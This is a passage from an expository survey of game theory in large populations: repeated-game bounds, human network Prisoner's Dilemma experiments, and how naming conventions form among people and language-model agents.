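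Sabourian's *Anonymous repeated games with a large number of players and random outcomes* (1990) derives a general version. The distribution of the random public signal depends only on the share of players taking each action, and it changes only slightly when these shares change slightly. One player among many then has almost no influence on what the others will see, so play in every round of an equilibrium is close to an equilibrium of the single-round game. Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky's *Large Non-Anonymous Repeated Games* extends the result to signals that can depend on which player took which action.

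These results require noise. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, give the example of a public signal that shows only whether everyone contributed. Without noise, any player who stops contributing is certain to change the signal, so the patience needed to sustain contributions does not depend on the size of the group.

To see what noise does, suppose 10,000 players each receive a payoff equal to the fraction of players who contribute, and each contributor pays 0.5. Each player independently and accidentally does the opposite of what it intends one time in ten. If everyone intends to contribute, the number of contributors averages 9,000, with a standard deviation of 30. Suppose everyone stops contributing for a while whenever that number falls below 8,940.

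1. This happens by accident in 2.28 per cent of rounds, and in 2.42 per cent if one player intends not to contribute.
2. That player saves 0.4 per round on average, so the punishment must cost it at least 280 to deter it.
3. Accidental punishments would then cost every player about 6 per round, while universal contribution is worth only 0.45 per round.

To keep accidental punishments tolerable, the threshold would have to be more than 30 standard deviations below the average. Punishment would then be so unlikely that only an astronomically large one could deter anyone. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that, with independent noise, collective punishments sustain cooperation in large groups only if 1/(1 − δ) grows almost exponentially with the number of players.

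Individual checks work much better. If an inspector checks a random 1 per cent of players each round, intending not to contribute raises a player's chance of being caught from 0.1 to 0.9 per cent. A penalty of 50 is enough to deter this, and an honest player loses only 0.05 per round on average to accidental penalties. These figures do not depend on the size of the group.

Sugaya and Wolitzky also have a bound that covers every kind of punishment. It requires that:

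- chance affects each player's outcome independently, and each possible outcome has at least a probability π, whatever the player does;
- the signal depends on the players' actions only through these outcomes;
- the difference between a player's best and worst payoffs in a round is at most u, however large the group.

Let C be the signal's channel capacity, the largest amount of information that one round's signal can carry about the individual outcomes. It is at most the natural logarithm of the number of possible signals. In any Nash equilibrium, the gain that players could make by switching to their best one-round action, averaged over players and rounds, is at most

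u × √2(1 − 2π)/π × √(δC/((1 − δ)N)).

If the signal in the 10,000-player game can take only two values and δ is 0.99, this bound does not rule out anything. With a million players, at most 28 per cent can intend to contribute on average, and with 100 million, at most 3 per cent. In general, when (1 − δ)N/C is very large, players behave nearly as they would in a single round, so the single-round density, here 0, is again a good prediction.

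The bound is almost tight. If the public signal consists of random checks on individual players, a folk theorem holds when (1 − δ)N·log(N)/C is close to zero. Whether players are patient enough therefore depends on the amount of information per player.

In some settings C stays the same as the group grows, because everyone sees only a market price, the state of a shared fishery or the output of a team. In others it grows in proportion to the group, as with online ratings of individual sellers or networks in which neighbours see each other's actions. Sugaya and Wolitzky's example of a large cartel is the federation of Quebec maple syrup producers, with more than 7,000 members. The federation monitors each member's sales and can impound the syrup of those who break its rules, so no one has to fear a general price war.

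Even with individual monitoring, cooperation may fail if some players never contribute. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2022), in *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games*, show that cooperation fails in large populations if the action these players are committed to guarantees them more than the population's average payoff. Voluntary contributions are then impossible even if the group can reward contributors with money.

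## People playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma on large networks

Under the folk theorem, patient neighbours can sustain almost any level of cooperation, so the theorem does not predict which level people will reach. Researchers have measured that level by having volunteers play a Prisoner's Dilemma on a network for dozens of rounds. In each round, a player either cooperates with all their neighbours or defects against all of them.

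In *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012), Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues ran the game with more than a thousand people. For each cooperating neighbour, a cooperator earned 7 and a defector earned 10. Neither earned anything from a defecting neighbour.

With these payoffs, a player with a cooperating neighbour earns more in that round by defecting, and a player with none earns 0 either way. Any set of choices in which no two cooperators are linked is therefore an equilibrium of the single round. The experiment's lattice of 625 players has roughly 10¹¹⁰ such equilibria, with cooperator densities from 0 to 0.48. In other experiments, cooperating earns less than defecting even when all neighbours defect, so the only single-round equilibrium is for everyone to defect.

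### Why imitation theories predicted a network effect

If players met at random, imitation would end cooperation. When a fraction ρ of players cooperate, a player with four neighbours earns 28ρ on average by cooperating and 40ρ by defecting, so players who copy more successful players switch to defection, as they do in the best-shot game.

Cooperators on a lattice can form blocks. A cooperator on the straight edge of a block has three cooperating neighbours and earns 21, while the defector facing it has one and earns 10. If players copy their most successful neighbour, that defector starts to cooperate and the block grows. Martin Nowak and Robert May showed in simulations in 1992 that cooperation can survive on a lattice in this way, an effect that became known as network reciprocity.

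Theorists expected hubs to help cooperation even more. When neighbours copy a cooperating hub, its payoff rises and they still have reason to copy it, whereas a defecting hub's payoff falls as its neighbours copy it. In the simulations of *Population Structure Induces a Symmetry Breaking Favoring the Emergence of Cooperation*, cooperation could dominate on scale-free networks but not on regular ones. The advantage depends on how payoffs add up over many neighbours. According to *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, hubs help when taking part in each interaction reduces a player's payoff only a little, but not when it reduces it a lot.

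### The Zaragoza experiment

The 1,229 players were students aged 17 and 18 from 42 schools in Aragón, Spain. The University of Zaragoza team placed 625 of them on a 25 × 25 lattice whose opposite edges joined up, so that everyone had four neighbours. The other 604 played on a network with hubs, where players had between two and 16 neighbours and most had two or three.

Everyone played 51 rounds with the same neighbours, then 59 rounds in which the software reshuffled the neighbours each time. Players had 20 seconds to choose. If they ran out of time, the computer chose for them, usually by repeating their last action. The computer made about a tenth of all choices. After each round, players saw what their neighbours had done and earned.

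With fixed neighbours, cooperation fell quickly from about 60 per cent to about 40 per cent, then drifted down to about 30 per cent. The curves for the two networks were nearly identical. On the network with hubs, cooperation showed no significant trend with the number of neighbours.

Cooperation was low from the start of the reshuffled rounds, but this comparison is hard to interpret because the same students had already played 51 rounds. *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (Grujić, Röhl and colleagues, 2012) analysed an experiment that avoided this problem by using different people for the two conditions, with 15 groups of 16 on fixed lattices and ten groups with changing neighbours. Cooperation was similar in both.

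The software rescaled each neighbour's earnings to the viewer's own number of neighbours, so a hub that earned more only because it had more neighbours did not look more successful. Players who wanted to copy high earners could not see the advantage that drives cooperation in the theory, which weakens the test of the prediction about hubs. The rescaling does not affect the test on the lattice, where everyone has four neighbours.

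### Moody conditional cooperation

Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues estimated how likely a player was to cooperate, given its own last action and the share s of its neighbours who had just cooperated. Straight lines fitted the data well:

| Player's last action | Lattice | Network with hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0.457 + 0.122s | 0.475 + 0.126s |
| Defected | 0.350 − 0.149s | 0.309 − 0.027s |

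People who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again if many of their neighbours had cooperated. People who had just defected did not respond in this way, and on the lattice they were somewhat less likely to cooperate when many neighbours had. This pattern is called moody conditional cooperation because a player's response to others depends on the player's own last move.

The pattern first appeared in a 2010 experiment in Madrid with 169 people on a 13 × 13 lattice. Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2014), in *A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments*, found it in the data from Madrid, from Zaragoza and from the 15 fixed lattices of 16 people in an experiment organised by a group in Plön. They then moved each person's sequence of actions to a random position on the lattice, so that people's neighbours in the data were no longer their real neighbours.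 The response to neighbours disappeared, apart from a trace due to the first two rounds.

### The density implied by measured responses

These response rates are enough for a mean-field calculation. On the lattice it goes as follows.

1. A share ρ of players cooperated in the last round. Assume that each player, whatever its own action, sees a share ρ of its neighbours cooperating.
2. The next density is ρ(0.457 + 0.122ρ) + (1 − ρ)(0.350 − 0.149ρ), which simplifies to 0.350 − 0.042ρ + 0.271ρ².
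3. A steady density must equal this expression. The only solution between 0 and 1 is 0.372.

From a starting density of 0.60, the formula gives 0.42 after one round and 0.38 after two, much like the quick drop in the experiment. The rates from the network with hubs give a steady density of 0.385. Unlike the coordination game, this game has only one solution, because people respond too weakly to their neighbours for both high and low cooperation to be stable.

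The agreement in level is partly built in, because the rates come from the play they are supposed to explain. The slow decline to 30 per cent is also missing. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues attribute that decline to people who stopped cooperating conditionally and became habitual defectors, and the number of people who rarely cooperated did grow over the 51 rounds.

The companion paper made a real prediction, because its rates came from Madrid. In *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012), Gracia-Lázaro, Cuesta and colleagues divided the population into mostly cooperators, mostly defectors and moody conditional cooperators. If P is the probability that a moody player cooperated in the last round, its probability for the next is

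(d + γρ)P + (a + βρ)(1 − P),

where d and γ describe the response after cooperating, and a and β the response after defecting. The density is the average over the three types.

In one of their examples, 5 per cent of players cooperate two-thirds of the time, 59 per cent cooperate a third of the time, and 36 per cent are moody, with d = 0.345, γ = 0.64, a = 0.224 and β = −0.072. The steady density of cooperation is 0.344, with moody players cooperating 31 per cent of the time. Simulations with 10,000 players gave the same level of cooperation on a lattice, a Poisson network and a scale-free network. The network strongly affected only the distribution of earnings, because a player's earnings depend on their neighbours' types.

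The model does not link payoffs to response rates, as its creators acknowledge. It can therefore predict the effect of changing the network if people respond as before, but not the effect of changing the payoffs.

### Why clustering matters little here

In the best-shot game, a player's choice depends on whether any neighbour contributes, so the calculation must account for correlation among neighbours' actions. Here the response is linear in the share of cooperating neighbours, so the average response depends only on the average share, regardless of that correlation.

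Correlation between a player's action and its neighbours' actions still matters, because cooperators and defectors respond differently to their neighbours. Let A be the average share of cooperating neighbours around cooperators minus the average share around defectors. On the lattice, clustering adds 0.271 × ρ(1 − ρ) × A to the density of cooperators in the next round. Even if A were 0.2, the steady density would rise only from 0.372 to 0.387.

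The effect would be larger if people responded more strongly. If everyone behaved like the moody type in the Madrid example, the steady density would be 0.31 without clustering and 0.38 at A = 0.2.

### Rings on which cooperation lasted

Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, used a game in which a player who cooperates pays c for each neighbour and gives each neighbour a benefit b. They tested a condition from evolutionary models in which players copy successful neighbours. These models predict that cooperation succeeds on a fixed network if b/c is greater than k, the number of neighbours.

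In the first experiment, 109 participants recruited through Yale played 50 rounds on rings where each player had two neighbours and the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) was 6. Cooperation stayed high when neighbours were fixed and declined when the experimenters reshuffled positions every round. The second experiment recruited 1,163 people online for 15 rounds and combined b/c ratios of 2, 4 and 6 with 2, 4 and 6 neighbours per player (k). With fixed neighbours, cooperation stabilised in the second half of the game where b/c exceeded k, and kept falling elsewhere. With reshuffling, cooperation again declined, even where b/c exceeded k.

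Clusters of cooperators formed only on the fixed rings with b/c above k, where defectors no longer earned significantly more than cooperators. An average that ignores who is linked to whom cannot explain the difference between fixed and reshuffled neighbours.

Most earlier experiments did not meet the condition. Rand and colleagues use a general ratio for games without a separate benefit and cost. For the Madrid and Zaragoza payoffs, this ratio is (10 + 7)/(10 − 7) = 5.67.

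| Experiment | Neighbours | Ratio | Ratio above number of neighbours? | Cooperation with fixed neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plön | 4 | 3 | No | Declined |
| Madrid | 8 | 5.67 | No | Declined |
| Zaragoza, lattice | 4 | 5.67 | Yes | Declined |
| Zaragoza, hubs | 3.13 on average | 5.67 | Yes | Declined |
| Yale rings | 2 | 6 | Yes | Stable |
| Online rings, three combinations | 2 or 4 | 4 or 6 | Yes | Stable |
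| Online rings, six combinations | 2, 4 or 6 | 2, 4 or 6 | No | Declined |

Among the experiments in the table, only Zaragoza conflicts with the condition. Rand and colleagues point out that it had only one run per network, and so provides just two independent observations. They also suggest that teenagers may experiment more than Rand and colleagues' own older participants. They name one other experiment, by Oliver Kirchkamp and Rosemarie Nagel, that met the condition without producing stable cooperation. It had a ratio of 5 and four neighbours. Its participants did not know the payoffs and had to infer them from each round's results, so they too may have experimented a great deal.

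The data support the point about experimentation. On the rings with b/c above k, a cooperator whose neighbours all cooperated switched to defection 5.1 per cent of the time, compared with 14.1 per cent on the other rings. On the Zaragoza lattice, the rate estimated from the fitted line is about 42 per cent, which is too high for clusters of cooperators to last. In the evolutionary theory, even a switching rate of 5.1 per cent raises the b/c required for four neighbours from 4 to 4.99.

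The theory can therefore fit the Zaragoza results, but only by taking as given how often people stop cooperating when their neighbours cooperate, which is much of what it was meant to explain. The condition b/c > k did not ensure that people in cooperating neighbourhoods would keep cooperating.

The success of the condition b/c > k also doesn't show that people imitate. When b/c is above k, one neighbour's cooperation is worth more than the cost of cooperating with all k neighbours, so a single neighbour's threat to stop cooperating is enough to deter defection. *Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties* (2018) argues that fixed neighbours help because they make direct reciprocity possible. Rand and colleagues had already argued that repetition alone cannot be the explanation, since cooperation declined in earlier experiments with fixed neighbours. But in most of those experiments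 b/c was also too low for a single neighbour's threat to work.

*Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents* (2024) repeated the ring design with language models as players. The agents responded less to others than people do, and often fell into a two-round cycle driven by their own last move. If every agent simply alternated between cooperating and defecting, a starting density of cooperators ρ would become 1 − ρ and then ρ again, so only the two-round average, 1/2, would be predictable.

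### Do people learn from payoffs?

Researchers disagree about why people follow the moody pattern. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found that the payoff differences people saw did not predict their next action. They concluded that people respond to what neighbours do and ignore what neighbours earn.

In the Plön data, people seemed more likely to switch when players who had chosen the other action earned more. Grujić and colleagues showed that this could be a by-product of the moody pattern, because payoff differences depend on how many neighbours cooperate. The payoff difference no longer mattered once they compared only players with the same number of cooperating neighbours. Simulated players who followed the moody rule also seemed to respond to payoffs, but simulated players who copied others based on payoffs did not show the moody pattern.

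*Do people imitate when making decisions?* reaches the opposite conclusion from an experiment designed to test this. Groups of 16 played 50 rounds on small lattices. Some groups saw their neighbours' actions and earnings, and others saw only the actions. People who saw earnings imitated neighbours who earned more, and more so when the difference was larger.

A third possibility is that people learn from their own payoffs, as Ezaki, Horita and colleagues (2016) propose in *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin*. Suppose people tend to repeat an action that has just earned them a high payoff. A cooperator with many cooperating neighbours earns a lot and cooperates again, while a defector with the same neighbours earns even more and defects again.

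If the tendency to repeat an action rose in proportion to its payoff, the effect of neighbours' cooperation would be 10/7, or 1.4, times as strong after defecting as after cooperating, and in the opposite direction. On the Zaragoza lattice, the fitted slopes are −0.149 after defecting and 0.122 after cooperating. Their sizes have a ratio of 1.2, which matches the prediction well within the margin of error. But on the network with hubs, the slope after defecting is only −0.027, which this simple rule does not explain.

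The pattern also varies between experiments. In the groups of four studied in *Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior*, people were more likely to cooperate when others had cooperated more, whether they themselves had just cooperated or defected. Their own last action changed only their baseline likelihood of cooperating.

Whether the network matters depends on which account is right. Cimini and Sánchez (2014), in *How evolution affects network reciprocity in Prisoner's Dilemma*, simulated many rules of behaviour and concluded that the network has no effect under rules that ignore neighbours' payoffs. *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity* (2017) found an exception, a rule under which players compare their own payoff with an aspiration level. When the benefit-to-cost ratio and the number of neighbours vary, the network has an effect under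 conditions consistent with an earlier experiment on people.

*Interdependence between individual and social learning shapes cooperation with asymmetric exploration* (Hou, She and colleagues, 2025) combines imitation with trial and error. In its model, a player sometimes tries the other action for a while and keeps it only if it earns a higher payoff. If a defector tries cooperating, neighbours may follow, which makes the change worthwhile if the trial lasts long enough. The model reproduces the moody pattern and the difference between experiments in which people switched mostly towards defection and those in which they switched mostly towards cooperation.

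Hou and colleagues compare only these broad features with the data and do not fit individual choices. They also say the Plön experiment met the condition b/c > k, but its ratio was 3 and players had four neighbours, so it did not. The original condition therefore already predicts the contrast between Plön and the rings, and no new mechanism is needed to explain it.

### Predicting one person's next move

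When 37.2 per cent of players cooperate, an observer who always guesses "defect" is right 63 per cent of the time. According to the fitted lines for the Zaragoza lattice, a player who has just cooperated has a 50 per cent chance of cooperating again, while one who has just defected has a 29 per cent chance of cooperating. An observer who knows a player's last action and how many neighbours cooperated does best to guess "cooperate" only if the player cooperated and at least two neighbours did too. If neighbours' actions are independent, this raises the share of correct guesses by only about one percentage point.

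An observer can probably learn more from people's habits. In Zaragoza, a few people cooperated in more than 70 per cent of rounds, a sizeable group in less than 20 per cent, and most somewhere in between.

Such differences also make it harder to tell whether mood affects players' choices. Suppose that half the players cooperate 60 per cent of the time and the other half 10 per cent, whatever happened in earlier rounds. Players who have just cooperated are mostly from the first half, and they cooperate again with probability 0.53, while those who have just defected cooperate with probability 0.25. This gap is as large as the one in Zaragoza, although nobody's mood has changed. Fixed habits cannot explain why people who had just cooperated responded to their neighbours, but they could explain much of the effect of a player's own last move.

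In this example, guessing from the density alone is right 65 per cent of the time, guessing from the last action 67 per cent, and guessing from each player's long-run habit 75 per cent.

Machine learning has so far predicted the overall level of cooperation better than the choices of individual people. Tan, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction of social dilemmas in networked populations via graph neural networks*, trained a neural network to predict cooperation from the links between players and samples of their past payoffs. For simulated players who follow an imitation rule, it predicted individual actions with 76 per cent accuracy on a lattice and 97 per cent on a scale-free network with an average degree of 2, but only 50 per cent on one with an average degree of 10. In an experiment with 49 people on a 7 × 7 lattice, the success they reported was in predicting the overall fraction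 who cooperated.

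## Conventions in groups of people and of language-model agents

In the naming game, players meet in pairs and each picks a name for the same object. Both earn money if the names match and lose money if they do not. Each then sees what the partner chose and moves on to another partner. Nobody gains from a disagreement, whereas in a Prisoner's Dilemma a player can gain by defecting against a neighbour who cooperates. The payoff for matching is the same for every name.

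If everyone can meet everyone, the only equilibria in which no player randomizes are those where all players use the same name. Suppose 12 of 24 players say Mary and 12 say Anna. Each player has 11 possible partners who use its own name and 12 who use the other, so each would do better by switching. A player in a minority would gain even more. There is one equilibrium for each name, and in each the share of players who use a name determines what everybody does. If the names are interchangeable, a theory based on averages can predict that the group will agree and how soon, but not which name it will choose.

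### How a small lead grows

*Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard model, in which each player keeps a list of names. A randomly chosen speaker says a name from its list to a randomly chosen listener. If the listener has that name too, both delete all their other names. Otherwise the listener adds it.

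Suppose there are only two names, A and B. Let a be the share of players who hold only A, b the share who hold only B, and u the share who hold both. One unit of time is a round of as many interactions as there are players.

1. When a player with only A speaks to one with only B, or the reverse, the listener ends up with both names. This reduces a and b by ab each.
2. When a player with only A speaks to one with both, the listener drops B. This adds au to a, and in the same way bu to b.
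3. When a player with both names speaks to one with only A, half the time the speaker says A and drops B, and half the time it says B and the listener adds B. The two effects on a cancel, and the same holds for b.
4. When both players hold both names, they both keep only the name that the speaker says. This adds u² to a and to b on average.

The mean-field equations are therefore

da/dt = u² + au − ab and db/dt = u² + bu − ab.

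Subtracting one from the other gives

d(a − b)/dt = u(a − b).

The lead of one name over the other grows in proportion to itself, at a rate equal to u, the share of players who hold both names. If a and b, the shares who hold only one name, are exactly equal, they settle at 0.382 each, with u = 0.236. From there, any lead doubles about every three rounds until the whole group uses one name.

If N players pick their first name at random, one name typically starts ahead by about 1/√N, which is 20 percentage points for 24 players and one point for 10,000. A lead grows tenfold in about ten rounds, so a population a hundred times larger needs only about ten more rounds to agree. Agreement takes longer if players can invent any name. De Nobili and colleagues note that the total number of interactions needed then grows as N^(3/2), so quadrupling the group doubles the number of interactions per player.

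### Where local names survive

*The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions* (Centola and Baronchelli, 2015) reports an experiment in which people recruited online played in pairs, each naming a picture of a face. Both partners earned $0.50 if they gave the same name and lost $0.25 if they did not. Participants did not know how many others were playing. The experiment compared three networks: a ring in which everyone was linked to the four nearest players, a random network in which everyone had four neighbours, and a group in which anyone could meet anyone.

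The calculation above draws every partner from the whole population, so its prediction is the same for all three network shapes. It was right only for the fully mixed groups. In mixed groups of 24, more than 60 per cent of players used the same name by round 12, and everyone used it by rounds 20 to 22. Players on the ring and the random network matched their neighbours sooner at first, and in some rings they matched half the time by round 4. But after 25 rounds their success rate was still no higher than 75 per cent, and on average a third of the players used the most popular name.

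Local names can last on the ring when players form blocks of three or more in a row, each block with its own name. No player then has more neighbours using any one other name than using its own, so nobody gains by switching. A ring of 24 can hold up to eight names this way. In a mixed group, a player rarely meets the same partner often enough for such a block to form.

Groups of 48 gave the same results for all three network shapes. In the single trial with 96 people, where anyone could be paired with anyone, one name took over about as quickly as in groups of 24. Games lasted about 30 rounds, so the experiment does not show whether the local names would have lasted in much longer games.

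### Overturning a convention

Once everyone uses the same name, a single player who tries another only loses money. But a group of players who persistently use a different name can change the convention. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018), 194 people played in ten mixed groups of 20 to 30. After each group had settled on a name, confederates of the experimenters began to use a different one and kept to it.

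The predicted tipping point comes from a model in which each player uses the name it has heard most often in its last 12 interactions. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, found it by simulation, at 24.2 per cent of the population. A mean-field calculation gives the same number. Let C be the share of committed players and x the chance that a randomly chosen player says the new name. Then

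x = C + (1 − C)·q(x),

where q(x) is the probability that the new name is in the majority among 12 names heard, with a coin toss for ties. At C = 0.21 the equation has a stable solution at x ≈ 0.23, where only about 2 per cent of the uncommitted players use the new name. As C rises, this solution approaches an unstable one. The two meet near x = 0.32 and disappear when C reaches 0.242, which leaves only x = 1.

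The experiment agreed with this prediction. In the five groups with at most 21 per cent confederates, an average of 6 per cent of the other players were using the new name at the end. In the five groups with 25 to 31 per cent confederates, between 72 and 100 per cent of the other players were. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference. But the model's threshold is sharp only over long play. Within the 45 or so rounds that the groups played, it is blurred between about 20 and 30 per cent, so ten small groups cannot locate it precisely.

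The threshold depends on how players respond to what they hear. With a memory of four interactions, the equation for x is the same as for permanent adopters with four neighbours in the coordination game, so the threshold is again 1/9. With a memory of 100, the simulated threshold is 40 per cent. Players in the standard naming game, who keep lists of names, are easier to convert. *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (2015) gives a threshold of about 10 per cent for them, or 7 per cent if only listeners revise their lists. The minorities that failed in the experiment were all larger than 10 per cent.

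A minority below the threshold can still win over the population by chance, but *Analytic Treatment of Tipping Points for Social Consensus in Large Random Networks* (2013) finds that the expected time for this grows exponentially with population size. Above the threshold, it grows only logarithmically.

### Language models as players

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran the game with agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. Every agent in a group used the same model. The prompt contained the payoffs (100 points for a match and −50 for a mismatch), the agent's last five interactions, and a question about what "Player 1" should choose. It did not mention a wider group.

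Groups of 24 agents choosing among ten letters always reached a shared convention, and they did so by round 15 with every model except Llama 2. Llama 3 agents also agreed in groups of 200 and with all 26 letters available.

M tended to win more often than Q. In 40 runs per model with only these two letters available, M won every time with Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, 36 times with Llama 2 and 26 times with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Yet agents with an empty memory showed no significant preference for either letter. The result for Claude is weak evidence of a bias, since a fair coin would give a split at least this uneven about 8 per cent of the time.

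Ashery and colleagues traced the bias to how agents respond to mixed experience. After one match, a Llama 3.1 agent almost always repeated its name, and after one mismatch it almost always switched to its partner's. After two mismatches in a row, agents treated the two names differently. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next with probability 0.85. An agent that had played Q against M and then M against Q chose Q next with probability 0.45.

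*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers the criticism that such agents may simply reproduce their training data. It says the aim was to see how these populations behave in an established experimental setting. Training data could well explain why agents repeat a name that has just worked. Training data are less likely to explain the bias, because Ashery and colleagues also found it when Llama 3 agents chose between two random six-character strings and had no initial preference for either.

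The researchers then repeated the test with committed minorities. The last column of the table gives the mean-field threshold for players who always choose the name they remember hearing most often.

| Model | Share needed to overturn M | Share needed to overturn Q | Share for majority followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 67% | 46% | 17% |
| Llama 3 | 12.5% | 2% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 | 42% | 0% | 17% |
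| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 21% | 17% |

Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any committed agents. The figures for Claude agents, and for Llama 3 agents defending M, are close to what simple majority following would give, while those for Llama 2 are far above it. The figures are rough because they come from ten runs per test, or three for Llama 3. The Llama 3 agents also had a shorter memory and played in groups of 48. For most models, the minority had to succeed within 30 rounds.

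### Why the winner is more predictable in large groups

A slight bias in the mean-field equations shows why group size matters. Suppose players who hold both names say A 55 per cent of the time. The lead of A then changes according to

d(a − b)/dt = u[(a − b) + 0.1(1 + u)].

A now gains even when the two names start level, and B wins only if it gets ahead by about 12 percentage points early on. This happens often in a group of 24, where chance alone typically gives one name a lead of 20 points, but practically never in a group of 10,000, where the typical lead is one point.

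*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in groups using Qwen QwQ-32B, Phi-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. For each of the 1,365 possible memories of up to five interactions, the researchers measured how likely an agent was to choose each of two words. They used these probabilities to simulate large groups with little computation, and the results closely matched runs with the language models. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended with "African" rose from 63 per cent to 72, 98 and 100 per cent as the groups grew. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the word pair.

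Their mean-field equation tracks the share of agents with each memory. In 32 of the 44 combinations of model and word pair that they tested, agreement on either word is a stable solution. The equation can still predict which word wins in a large group because every agent starts with an empty memory, so play always follows the same path from the same starting point. A group whose agents all remembered the other word would keep using it.

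An agent's first choice is a poor predictor of the word its group settles on. Although their initial tendencies were nearly identical, Qwen and Phi-4 groups settled on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 groups settled on "his". When Llama 3.1 agents choose between "less" and "more", agreement on either word is unstable, and large groups kept using both.

### Fitting simpler laws to agents

De Nobili and colleagues described a language model's behaviour with two probabilities. In their version of the game, the listener's model answers yes or no to a proposed name. It says yes with probability π if the name is already on the listener's list, and with probability φ if it is not. After a yes, both players keep only that name. In the two-name equations, the lead grows at the rate u(3π − 2φ − 1)/2 instead of u, so a group moves towards agreement only if 3π − 2φ is above 1.

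Mistral 7B met this condition easily, with π near 1 and φ at most about 0.15. Phi-3 14B contradicted it in both directions. At the lowest randomness setting, π was about 0.75 and φ about 0, which should produce agreement, yet 150 agents had not agreed after 175,000 interactions. At the highest setting, π was about 0.30 and φ about 0.04, which should prevent agreement, yet the agents agreed within roughly 10,000 interactions. The condition assumes two names and constant rates, but the agents could choose from 10,000 words, and at the lowest setting each accumulated more than 30.

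De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, studied a different game, in which agents earn nothing for agreeing and see the current opinion of everyone else. If m is the margin between the two opinions, from −1 to 1, an agent supports the first with probability

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1].

This fitted nine of the ten models tested, all except GPT-3.5 Turbo. The average opinion must then satisfy m = tanh(βm), the Brock–Durlauf equation without a private leaning, so a lasting majority requires β above 1. The experimenters randomly swapped the names of the two opinions to cancel any bias, so the equation predicts the size of the majority but not which opinion it holds.

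Unanimity requires a larger β. When almost everyone agrees, an agent that reconsiders dissents with probability about e^(−2β). A group of N agents then has fewer than one dissenter on average only if β is above ½ ln N, which is 1.96 for 50 agents and 3.45 for 1,000. De Marzo and colleagues found that β tends to fall as groups grow, and drops below this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, β was still above the limit at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested.

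*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes these critical sizes to agents recognising a narrow majority less reliably in a large group, although they recognise a clear one in a group of any size. It argues that a critical size exists only because β falls below 1 as the group grows. This is true of a lasting majority, but unanimity has a size limit even if β stays constant, at about 55 agents for β = 2.

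### What carries over from people to agents

People and agents both reached a shared convention in mixed groups without knowing that there was a group to coordinate. Committed members could overturn the convention in both cases, but the share needed was 21 to 25 per cent for people and 0 to 67 per cent for agents. Part of this difference comes from memory, because the experimenters limited agents to their last three or five interactions, while a memory of about 12 interactions best fits people's choices.

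It is unclear whether people share the agents' collective bias. To check that familiar names were not driving agreement, Centola and Baronchelli gave some groups a list of ten names in random order, and those groups behaved like the others. But they ran only eight trials with 24 people, spread over three network shapes, which is too few to detect a moderate bias towards particular names. Groups of people may be less biased because their members' leanings could partly cancel out, whereas agents based on the same model share the same slight asymmetries, which add up across a group.

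Mixed groups of people and agents do not simply fall between all-human and all-agent groups. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) used a related game in which players describe things to one another. Agreement was 8 per cent stronger when one player in eight was an agent than in groups made up only of people. At intermediate shares, people and agents tended towards different wordings, and agreement was weaker. When three-quarters of the players were agents, agreement was about as strong as with one in eight, but people had adopted the agents' way of describing things rather than the reverse.
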